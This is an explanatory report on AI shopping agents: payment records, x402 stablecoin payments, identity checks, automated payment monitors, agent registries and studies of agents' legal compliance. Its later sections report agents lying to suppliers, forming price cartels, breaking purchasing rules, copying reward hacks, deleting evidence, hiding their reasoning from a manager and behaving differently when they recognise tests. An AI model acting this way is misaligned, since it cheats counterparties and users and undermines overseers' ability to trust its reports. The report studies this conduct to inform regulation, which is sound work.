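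| US | Bank Secrecy Act; sanctions; state licences for money transmitters | NIST's work on agent standards |

### What a usable transaction record holds

None of these regimes sets a standard format for recording an agent's purchase. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), an FCA-commissioned report on AI in consumer finance, argues that regulators and consumers need to know what an agent did, on what authority and with what result. The DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, also called for auditable records in a March paper, but Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* notes that the paper isn't official policy.

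Suppose the runner's agent buys the shoes on Tuesday night and they arrive the following Monday, three days late. A usable record would have seven entries.

| Entry | The runner's record | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Road shoes, size 9, under $120, here by Friday" | Whether the runner mentioned the deadline |
| Permission | Signed mandate for one model, three shops and $120 | Whether the order was within the limits |
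| Agent version | The model, settings and tools in use on Tuesday night | Whether an update caused the error, and who else it affected |
| Data seen | The shop's address and page, with standard delivery free and express delivery for $6 | What the agent had to go on, including any hidden instructions |
| Action | One pair ordered for $112 with standard delivery | What the agent did, whatever it later reported |
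| Approval | A fingerprint on Monday's mandate; none for the final basket | Whether a person saw this order before payment |
| Outcome | Shop's confirmation, delivery date and refund request | Whether the shop kept its promise and what the runner lost |

Together these entries suggest that the agent made the mistake. It had been told about Friday, and express delivery would have brought the total to $118, within the limit. An investigator would need the page the agent saw to tell whether the shop had offered express delivery, and the instruction to see that anything was wrong with the order.

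The record should come from the software that carried out each step, because a model asked afterwards why it chose standard delivery can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, proposes a "Policy Decision Record" that would let outsiders verify how a system applied its rules to each transaction. It would strengthen the permission entry by adding the result of the check to the limit.

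Records can also help banks and regulators detect fraud before anyone complains. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) notes that fraud systems often treat a burst of payments as a sign of a stolen account, though a genuine agent may place several orders within seconds. A bank that could see the original instruction and the agent's history would be better able to distinguish a genuine agent from a thief. If hundreds of agents running the same version bought from one copycat shop, a regulator with records from several banks could spot a pattern that no single bank would notice.

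Companies still have to decide how long to keep these records. British customers have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so a log deleted after six months could be gone before a dispute begins. But the pages an agent has seen may include private emails from people who never agreed to use the agent, and data protection law discourages companies from keeping more than they need. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the seven entries for the full 13 months, limit the record of data seen to the pages that affected the order, and delete everything else sooner.

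Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that some respondents in a DRCF report on consumers and AI called for traceable logs of what agents do. If the user or the bank received a signed copy of the log at the time of purchase, the developer couldn't change the log later without being detected.

### One x402 payment

When the runner pays by card, the card issuer knows who the runner is and keeps its own record of the charge. Some agents pay instead with stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually dollars. In 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets software make such payments over the web.

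Suppose the runner has given an agent $20 in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle. The agent needs to find out which of the three shops has the shoes in stock, and a data service sells that information for one cent.

1. The agent asks the service for the stock data.
2. The service replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the token, the blockchain, the address to pay and a time limit. The price appears as 10,000 units, because one USDC has a million.
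3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation that names the payer, the recipient and the amount. It also has an expiry time and a one-time number, so nobody can use it twice.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The service checks the signature and the balance, or asks a facilitator to do so. A facilitator is a company that checks x402 payments and submits them to the blockchain.
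6. The facilitator submits the authorisation, and one cent moves from the agent's address to the service's.
7. The service sends the stock data and a receipt.

This can take a few seconds, and the runner needs no account with the data service. The fixed fee on a card payment, often about 30 cents, would make a one-cent sale unprofitable. The facilitator can't increase the amount or change the recipient, because the signature covers both.

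The blockchain records the two addresses, the amount and the time, but not the runner's name, what the runner asked for or whether the data was correct. Algithami also warns that blockchain payments are irreversible and that anyone who gets the private key controls the money. If the service sends yesterday's stock list, the agent can ask for its cent back, but no bank can reverse the payment.

### Identity checks, sanctions and freezes

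Money-laundering law requires certain businesses, including banks, exchanges and companies that hold cryptocurrency for others, to identify their customers. An AI agent can't be the customer because it isn't a legal person. If an exchange holds the agent's $20, its customer is the runner who opened the account. British rules also require firms to identify anyone who acts for a customer and confirm their authority, but the rules refer to a "person", so it is unclear what firms should check about an agent. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) finds no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to software.

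The checks are much weaker if the agent holds its own private key. No company holds the money, so no wallet provider has to identify the runner. The data service sees only an address, and sellers of stock data generally have no duty to check their customers' identity. Circle identifies the customers who buy USDC directly from it, but most people buy it from an exchange. That exchange's records may be the only link between the agent's address and the runner.

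It is less clear whether the facilitator has to identify anyone. In 2019 guidance, FinCEN, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, gave weight to who controls the money. A facilitator that only submits signed payments can argue that it never controls the money, but one that held customers' balances would have a much weaker case.

Sanctions law applies more widely. An American business in any industry is barred from dealing with people under US sanctions, and it can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know who they were. The data service, the facilitator and any wallet provider therefore have a reason to screen payments, though x402 doesn't require it. A service that earns one cent per sale can't spend much on checks, so a facilitator that serves many sellers is better placed to do them. But comparing wallet addresses with a sanctions list catches only those that investigators already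 know, and creating a new address is practically free.

Several companies can stop the money at different points. An exchange can block an account it holds, and Circle can freeze USDC at any address. A facilitator can only refuse to submit a payment, and the seller could then try another facilitator. By January 2027 the GENIUS Act, the American law on stablecoins, will require the issuers it covers to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order. A freeze prevents further spending but doesn't return the money to a victim. It also comes too late if the agent or a thief has already swapped the tokens for another currency.

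The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is consulting until 24 December on changes to its Financial Crime Guide that cover AI and cryptoassets, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). The guide is for firms that the FCA supervises for financial crime, which wouldn't include someone who runs an agent and gives it its own key.

### An agent's own wallet and a named person's account

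Algithami separates delegated execution, in which an agent acts on someone else's authority, from autonomous signing, in which it signs transactions itself. For a supervisor, the most important difference is whether a regulated company stands between the agent and the money.

| Question | Agent holds its own key | Agent spends from the runner's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who has checked the runner's identity? | Possibly the exchange that sold the tokens | The account provider |
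| Who screens for sanctions? | Perhaps the facilitator | The account provider |
| Who can stop the next payment? | The stablecoin issuer, or anyone else with control of the wallet | The account provider or the runner |
| What limits the loss? | The balance and any rules in the wallet | The mandate and the account's limits |
| What if a payment is wrong? | The recipient must agree to return it | The runner may have refund or dispute rights |

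A wallet can also combine the two approaches. Newer designs let the runner keep the main key and give the agent a second key with limited powers, and Wang's AESP applies the user's policy before signing anything. These controls protect the runner from the agent, but they don't identify the runner to anyone else.

A low balance has the same limitation. It caps the runner's loss at $20, but a criminal who ran 10,000 such wallets could move $200,000 in amounts too small to attract much attention individually. A monitoring system would have to detect that one person controlled them all and act quickly, because the agents could empty the wallets within seconds.

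### Automated monitors that can hold a payment

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, argue that people will often be unable to oversee agents in real time. They compare agent markets with high-speed share trading and the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. They propose tiered oversight, in which automated systems watch transactions and can hold suspicious ones, while people handle the cases that need judgement.

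The volume of payments supports their argument. Mills reports that in one week of February 2026, Alipay, a Chinese payment service, processed 120 million transactions started by agents, or almost 200 a second.

But even an accurate monitor would hold many legitimate payments. Suppose one in every 1,000 of those 120 million transactions was fraudulent, and a monitor caught 90% of the fraud while wrongly holding 1% of everything else. It would hold 108,000 fraudulent payments and about 1.2 million legitimate ones, so about one in 12 held payments would be fraudulent. Reviewing the legitimate ones alone, at five minutes each, would take 2,500 people working 40 hours a week. If a second automated check released 90% of those legitimate payments, 250 people could review the rest, but the check would also release some fraudulent payments.

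If a monitor wrongly holds a payment because it doesn't recognise the shop, the runner could miss a flash sale. The bank might not be able to explain the delay, since British law can make it an offence to reveal that a firm has reported a suspicion of money laundering. Monitors could reduce the harm by holding only payments that are large or go to a new recipient, and by releasing them automatically unless someone finds a reason to extend the hold. An hour's delay matters little for a new supplier's invoice, but it makes a live stock check useless because the item may have sold out by then.

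It is also unclear who should run the monitors. A developer would have a reason to let its own agents' payments through, while a government system would collect a very large amount of information about what people buy. If the monitors used the same models as the agents, the same hidden text might fool both. A monitor can't hold a payment that doesn't pass through it, so an agent with its own key could avoid the system unless facilitators or stablecoin issuers took part.

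Mills wants the FCA to adopt AI in its supervisory work but would keep human supervisors responsible for key decisions. A brief automatic hold is compatible with that approach if a person decides whether to freeze the money for longer.

### Registering each agent to a legal person

Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical standards can confirm that an agent exists and has access to a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They call this the "legal attribution gap". Mills describes a similar problem in the UK, which has no register of the companies that operate agents, so a bank may be unable to tell a customer's agent from an impostor.

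The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each agent to at least one identified person or company. It would link the registration to legal terms that software can read, and check what the agent does against those terms as it happens. The terms could take account of the law in force at that moment. If the runner's terms allowed up to $120 and required delivery by Friday, the system could reject both the $140 purchase and the slow delivery. The responsible person could also withdraw the agent's authority.

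Registration would let an investigator see that one person was behind the 10,000 small wallets, but only if the criminal had registered them honestly. The card networks' registries already identify the developers of many shopping agents. AULA would go further by identifying who is responsible for each agent, including agents that never use a card.

Deciding what counts as one agent would be hard. Muse has had more than 10 million downloads since its American launch in September, so registering each user's agent separately could create millions of entries for Muse alone. Developers also change their models often, and an agent may create several temporary helpers for a single task. Registering every helper would make the register enormous and constantly out of date, but a single entry covering them all would be less useful for identifying which system made a mistake.

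Naming a responsible person also doesn't settle who should pay. If the runner were registered, the developer could cite the register as evidence that the runner had accepted responsibility for the trail shoes. If the developer were registered, a small company could accept responsibility for losses its agents caused but it had no money to cover. The register would have to distinguish between the person who gives instructions and the company that controls the software, and might also have to require insurance.

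The automatic checks would also be less reliable for a term such as "suitable for road running" than for a price limit. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that people and agents outside the framework limit what it can do, and list testing it in practice among the open questions.

Criminals have little reason to register honestly, so the system depends on shops and banks refusing agents that aren't on the register. Whoever ran the register could then exclude a developer from much of the economy, and the cost of complying could shut out hobbyists and small companies. Mills recommends a less ambitious start, with the FCA developing standards for trusted agents as part of its work on open finance, the sharing of financial data with a customer's permission. Mills admits the main drawback is that open finance may mature more slowly than the agents it is supposed to govern.

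## Tests of whether agents obey the law when they trade

Mandates, registries and payment monitors restrain an agent from outside, and they mostly check where the money goes. They would not detect it if the runner's agent got its $112 price by falsely telling the shop that a competitor had offered $95. Whether an agent lies like this depends on the agent itself, and researchers have begun to test agents in situations where breaking a rule gives the agent an advantage.

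The results are easy to misread because the tests mix very different kinds of conduct. An agent that joins a price cartel breaks the law, even if its user is happy with the profits. An agent that pays $140 when its user set a limit of $120 disobeys an instruction. If it stays within that limit but pays $119 for shoes that another shop sells for $90, it has only made a bad bargain.

### What developers tell their models about the law

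OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, and OpenAI's own top-level rules override anything a business or user asks for. In the versions published in 2025, those rules barred the model from illegal activity, including acting illegally itself. A user therefore can't authorise an agent to fix prices. The Spec also told the model not to appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality. An agent that received a price-fixing proposal should decline it but not report the sender to the authorities on its own initiative.

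Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to act as a highly ethical and conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant laws and not deceiving outsiders on a client's behalf. The few absolute prohibitions cover catastrophes such as biological weapons, not ordinary commercial lawbreaking. Claude therefore has to weigh such lawbreaking against other considerations, though Anthropic clearly expects it to obey the law.

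Anthropic's honesty standard for Claude is stricter than commercial law. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, and in a negotiation it should be honest with the other side without representing that side's interests. Suppose the runner would pay up to $120 and the agent tells a seller, "I can't go above $100." American law generally allows bluffs about how much a buyer would pay, but this is still a lie under Anthropic's standard. Inventing an offer from another shop is more serious because it is a false statement of fact. In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had made up a rival's offer to get a higher rent.

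Developers train their models to follow the rules in both documents, but the models may still break them. Nothing enforces either document the way a card network enforces the approval step in ChatGPT Wallet.

### The proposal for law-following AI

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers should design advanced agents to refuse illegal acts even when those acts would serve the user. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary on the proposal, traces it to the law on human agents. A human shopper who commits fraud for a client is personally liable and so has a reason to refuse. The law of agency relies on this to keep clients from profiting by delegating wrongdoing. Software isn't personally liable, so the developer would have to build the refusal into the agent.

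Users may not know that their agent faces a legal question. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up founder who assigns market research to one agent, a product prototype to another and the investor pitch to a third, and supervises none of them. The first may breach websites' terms while collecting data, the second may infringe patents, and the third may produce forecasts that amount to fraud, although the founder did not ask for any of this. Courts may struggle to decide who is liable, but the agents' conduct will still either comply with the law or violate it.

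The proposal is easiest to apply where the law is clear, but much commercial law is vague. If a shop's sales agent calls a product "the most comfortable shoes you'll ever own", courts usually treat that as harmless sales talk. But "recommended by podiatrists" is a factual claim that has to be true. Lawyers would disagree about many statements that fall between these two, and a model that refused to make any of them would be bad at selling.

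Laws also conflict. Suppose a shoe brand wants shops to agree not to sell below $110, and a shop lets its pricing agent decide whether to agree. American federal law has judged such agreements case by case since 2007, whereas EU competition law treats them as a serious restriction that is almost always unlawful. A shop that sells in both places can't give its agent one rule for both, and US state laws may add further differences.

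Some laws depend on a person's state of mind, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and colleagues, points out that concepts such as intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI. It adds that legislators wrote existing laws for people, so those laws may allow conduct that is harmless from one person but harmful at the speed and scale of AI agents. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get round the rules against market manipulation and do damage without breaking any law.

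A workable agent would probably refuse to do anything clearly illegal and ask a person about doubtful cases. Those questions would bring back some of the interruptions users wanted to avoid. The developer would have to decide how much doubt justifies a question, and a developer that sells convenience has a reason to set that threshold high.

### Buying against a rule

In the best-known early test, from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated firm. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) recounts that, under pressure from a manager, GPT-4 made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid its reasoning from that manager. A human trader could go to prison for doing this. Strong prohibitions in GPT-4's instructions made the deception rarer but did not end it.

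Okamoto and colleagues' own experiment is closer to ordinary buying. They had 12 models each act as a company's purchasing assistant in a simulated Slack chat and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The instructions included a state regulation requiring purchases above $1,000 to come from suppliers certified to ISO 14001, an environmental standard. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The uncertified suppliers also offered better quality and faster delivery.

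When the instructions stated the rule as a plain requirement, 10 of the 12 models obeyed it every time. Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time.

The fine equals the amount saved by breaking the rule. If the chance of an audit is 10%, the expected fine is only $240, so an agent that treats the fine as a price will break the rule. People sometimes reason the same way. In a study of daycare centres, more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness, apparently because they saw it as a fee.

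Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These figures probably overstate the lawbreaking, because an uncertified purchase counted as non-compliance even in versions where the instructions said that certification was not mandatory. The clear cases are those in which a purchase would break both the law and an instruction from the company. Pressure from managers and employees also caused many failures, which matters for businesses whose staff can message the agent directly.

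Most of the violations would be easy to find in a log, because in 96% of more than 6,000 cases the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning before explaining why it had chosen someone else. Ten of the 12 models had open weights, which anyone can download, and none was among the most capable models of late 2026.

In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) tested whether agents would obey a law that nobody had mentioned. They asked 11 models to choose images for a commercial website, merchandise and a pitch to investors. Half of the 200 images were free to use and half were copyrighted stock photographs. A suitable free image was always available, but the agent had to open an image's metadata to tell whether it was free.

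Agents often chose copyrighted images, at a rate similar to that of people without legal training. But when the instructions were to respect intellectual property, agents were substantially more likely than people to choose a protected image. Open-weight models also did worse under some kinds of pressure, such as a user in a hurry.

Some of this was probably carelessness, since an agent that never opened the metadata would pick a copyrighted image about half the time by chance. But copyright infringement doesn't require intent under American law, so a company that used such an image without a licence or a defence would be liable either way. A developer could prevent many of these violations with a fixed rule that the agent must check the licence first.

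### A simulated year of running a vending machine

The most detailed evidence on commercial honesty comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in business. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and answers complaints. In a competitive version, Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another.

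Inc. Russia describes a game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that had cost $1.50 a bottle for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus sold no water that night and matched the lower price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

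If companies did this, Sol's undercutting would not be a defence, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits the agreement itself. Opus also couldn't sue Sol for breaking its promise, because courts don't enforce cartels. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games and broke 11 agreements with competitors, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi.

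Newer models did better on price-fixing but not on honesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion in six solo runs of each model and four Arena games between them. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about 30 times. But all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a competing supplier that its current price was $1.00. It had asked its own supplier for that price, and the supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price.

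Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This test is sensible because models often misremember prices. The table is a rough guide to how American law would treat the main kinds of conduct in a real business.

| Conduct in the simulation | Examples | In a real business |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing minimum prices with competitors | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Illegal and potentially a crime |
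| Inventing a price to get a discount | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | Possibly fraud, if the supplier relied on it and lost money |
| Keeping goods the supplier forgot to charge for or sent twice | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | The buyer usually owes the money or the goods; hiding the mistake may be theft |
| Refusing customers' refunds | Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | Unlawful if the customer was entitled to one |
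| Undercutting a price agreed with competitors | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Lawful in itself, and good for customers |
| Paying a fraudulent supplier | Opus 4.8 | A bad bargain, with the buyer as the victim |

Most of this conduct is consistent with the goal of making as much money as possible. A business that gave an agent that goal and checked only the bank balance might not discover the conduct until a supplier and a competitor shared information about it.

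GPT-6 Astra made the most money, with an average final balance of $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. GPT-6 Sol lied and finished with $14,428, while Opus 5.5 lied and finished with $9,235. The models differ in ability, so these figures don't isolate the effect of lying on profit. A better test would compare one model's profits with and without a ban on lying.

An agent that deceives less can still be easy to defraud. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 had dropped most of its predecessors' deceptive behavior, though it still fixed prices. But it sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a supplier's "membership". Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's memory and made it forget things. If so, the losses may have had little to do with its deceiving less.

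The number of runs is small. In other business simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Claude Fable 5 and in 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Opus 5.5's clean record may also partly reflect its opponents, neither of which took part in a cartel, whereas Opus 5 played against a model that proposed one.

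### Higher prices without an agreement

Shops' pricing agents can also keep prices high without exchanging a single message. Suppose two shops sell the same running shoe. If they compete, each earns $10,000 a month, and if both keep the price high, each earns $14,000. A shop that undercuts the other earns $20,000 for one month, but the other then retaliates and both earn $10,000 from then on. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of next month's profit. Keeping the price high pays if

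14,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 20,000 + 10,000δ / (1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 0.6. Two sufficiently patient shops can therefore sustain the higher price, each because it expects the other to retaliate.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with agents that mostly ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025. Each agent set prices repeatedly and saw its own sales and profit, but not the formula for demand. To make some agents patient and others short-sighted, the instructions told them to maximise profit over different periods.

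| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent against an older type of learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The runner has three shops to choose from, the number that led to the highest prices in the experiment. If the competitive price were $112, a 36% increase would bring it to about $152, and an agent with a $120 limit would never buy. American law generally allows companies to watch each other's prices and respond independently, so the runner would pay more or go without shoes even though nobody had broken a law or disobeyed an instruction. The legal position would be very different if the shops' managers had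 agreed to use the same software to keep prices up.

The way a company sets up its agent matters as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer and most ordinary pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of their competitors' prices and chose a new price each round kept prices high. Other agents received summaries of past results and chose a spread of possible prices for the next 25 rounds. When two agents of this second kind competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level.

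Bichler and colleagues rightly avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Their result also implies that enforcement is harder, because a competition authority that read only the agent's instructions might find nothing suspicious. The agent's behavior depends partly on what data it receives and how often it changes its price. Both studies use very simple markets, where no new shop can open and undercut everyone.

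### Cheating that spreads from one agent to another

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently after it sees other agents break rules without penalty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade code written only to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

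Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Of the agents that saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% also cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

This conduct breaks an instruction, not a law. In the closest commercial equivalent, a company's purchasing agents would share a log. Suppose company policy requires a manager's approval for orders above $1,000, and one agent splits an $1,800 order in two to avoid asking for it. Vaid's results suggest that other agents might copy the trick if the log marks both halves as accepted, and splitting orders could then become routine.

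The results apply less directly to competing companies, which don't show each other their logs. A shop's agent can see a competitor's prices but not any lies behind its supply contracts. Still, agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheating even when the work they saw came with no verdict on it. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Okamoto and colleagues also found that telling a purchasing agent how another agent had fared with an audit could lead it to break the rule, so examples can affect agents outside programming too.

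An honest solution could never pass in Vaid's experiments, so the agents had an unusual temptation to cheat. A shopping agent can usually complete its task honestly, perhaps at a slightly higher price. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

Agents that had copied an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. A company could therefore start each purchase with a clean memory. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and two after a second. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated after a warning in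 that case.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Yet the same model invented prices to deceive suppliers in Vending-Bench. One possible explanation is that Vaid stated the rule explicitly, while the vending machine's owner mainly asked it to make money. A business can't infer from a good result in one test that a model will be honest in another.

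### Bad bargains

Agents also trade badly without breaking any rule. Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and pay. The agents strongly tended to accept the first reasonable offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering a better product. If the runner's agent shopped this way, it might buy the $119 pair because that shop answered first, and the $120 limit would not prevent it.

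Anthropic observed a related problem with real goods in Project Deal, where Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees and closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. People whose agents ran on a stronger model got better prices, and those with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. This is not fraud, and no instruction forbade it, but users can't complain about a bad bargain they never discover. In a market where agents negotiate with each other, the user with the cheaper subscription might lose a little on every purchase.

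### Whether simulated conduct predicts real conduct

Much of this evidence may not show how models would behave in real trade, because a model that knows its customers are imaginary may see no harm in cheating them. Models do reason this way. Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed messages to competitors before it joined a cartel and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because the customer was part of the simulation.

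A model that recognises a test could also behave better than it otherwise would, because it thinks researchers are watching. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. A good result from a newer model may therefore be harder to interpret than one from an older model.

The game explanation doesn't fit every case. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later pursued it anyway, calling it market stabilisation. It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. If it had treated the simulation as only a game, it should have been willing to do both. Andon Labs speculates that it avoided conduct that was easy to detect, though one evaluation can't establish that.

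Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life but that nobody has yet shown that current models can, according to Inc. Russia. He is right that developers shouldn't assume they can. A shopping agent may have trouble telling a practice website from a real one, and an agent that lies whenever it suspects a simulation will sometimes lie in a real transaction.

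A simulation is easier to dismiss when its plot is dramatic. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), agents told to put company profit first delete messages about a chief executive who has silenced a whistleblower. The researchers designed the plot to put as much responsibility as possible on the agent, and they expect real cases to be much less dramatic. The order for toner cartridges used by Okamoto and colleagues looks like ordinary office work. They set it in a Slack chat partly to make it harder to recognise as a test, and several models still broke the rule.

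Live trials avoid the problem, but so far the agents in them have mostly made bad deals. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. *Project Vend* (Willison, 2025) reports that employees talked it into numerous discounts and that it gave away items including a tungsten cube. It lost the most on metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, the agent went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

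Anthropic's account of Project Vend's second phase describes two legal mistakes by its agents. The agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions months in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 federal law bans onion futures. One agent also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Both mistakes seem to have come from ignorance of the law rather than a plan to evade it. A test that tempts an agent to break a rule it has just read would miss such mistakes, but Copyright-Bench might catch similar ones because it requires the agent to look for the legal problem.

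These accounts include no cartels or invented quotes, which is only weak evidence that agents are honest in real life. The early trials used older models, and an office shop with no competitor nearby has nobody to fix prices with. Employees who enjoyed tricking the agent were also more likely to exploit it than to be cheated by it. Andon Labs has since tried a broader test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google start real online businesses. Every business it lists has lost money and none has made more than four sales, so the agents have had few customers to mistreat.

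Small samples would be a problem even in a busier market. If a model told no lies in 30 real negotiations, its true rate of lying could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Researchers can't ethically get a larger sample by letting an agent defraud real suppliers, but they could examine negotiations that businesses' agents are already conducting and compare each price the agent quoted to a supplier with the invoices and offers in its records. Andon Labs already makes this comparison in its simulation, and a company that keeps its agents' emails could do the same.

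## What developers disclose about these agents

Outside researchers rely on simulations partly because the companies that run real agents publish little about how purchases turn out. A shopper choosing between dots and Muse can easily learn when each asks for approval, but will struggle to find out how often either buys the wrong thing.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The most systematic study of what developers disclose is the 2025 AI Agent Index, compiled by researchers from Cambridge, MIT, Harvard and other institutions. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidate agents and kept 30. Each agent had to be publicly available, able to handle varied tasks with little supervision, and either widely searched for or made by a large or prominent developer. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five were browser agents and 13 were platforms for businesses to build their own agents.

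The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, on subjects from ownership and price to emergency stops and safety tests. They used only public information available by 31 December 2025 and did not test the agents' behaviour. They sent the companies draft entries and gave them four weeks to make corrections. About 23% responded, but the Index received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

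The researchers found no information for 227 fields. Among the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the other fields. Business platforms had the highest share of empty safety fields (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat assistants (44%). Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23.

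A filled field may still contain little information, since the average entry is 14 words long. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but four of those entries refer to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that many other products also use. The Index's instructions generally excluded tests of a model alone, but the Opus card has a section on the misuse of agents, which may justify the exception.

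The same difficulty probably explains an inconsistency in the paper. In two places, Staufer and colleagues list four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, on the project's website, also gives four, but describes them as the agents, out of the 13 with the highest autonomy, that have any published "agentic safety evaluations". Two is probably the better count of dedicated documents, since the count of four seems to include agents that only have some relevant tests.

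For 21 agents, the Index found no documented default for telling people that they are dealing with AI. The researchers checked documentation, not behaviour, so some of these agents may tell people anyway. But a seller who receives a message from one of them can't know in advance whether it will identify itself as AI.

None of the Index's 45 fields is about payments, and none covers spending limits, refunds, fraud losses or responsibility for a wrong order. The price field covers what the developer charges for the agent, not what the agent may spend. Purchases come up mainly under approval rules, where the researchers found four browser agents that asked before high-risk steps such as payments. Another field covers the record of an agent's actions, which could help in a dispute. Ten agents gave users a detailed record.

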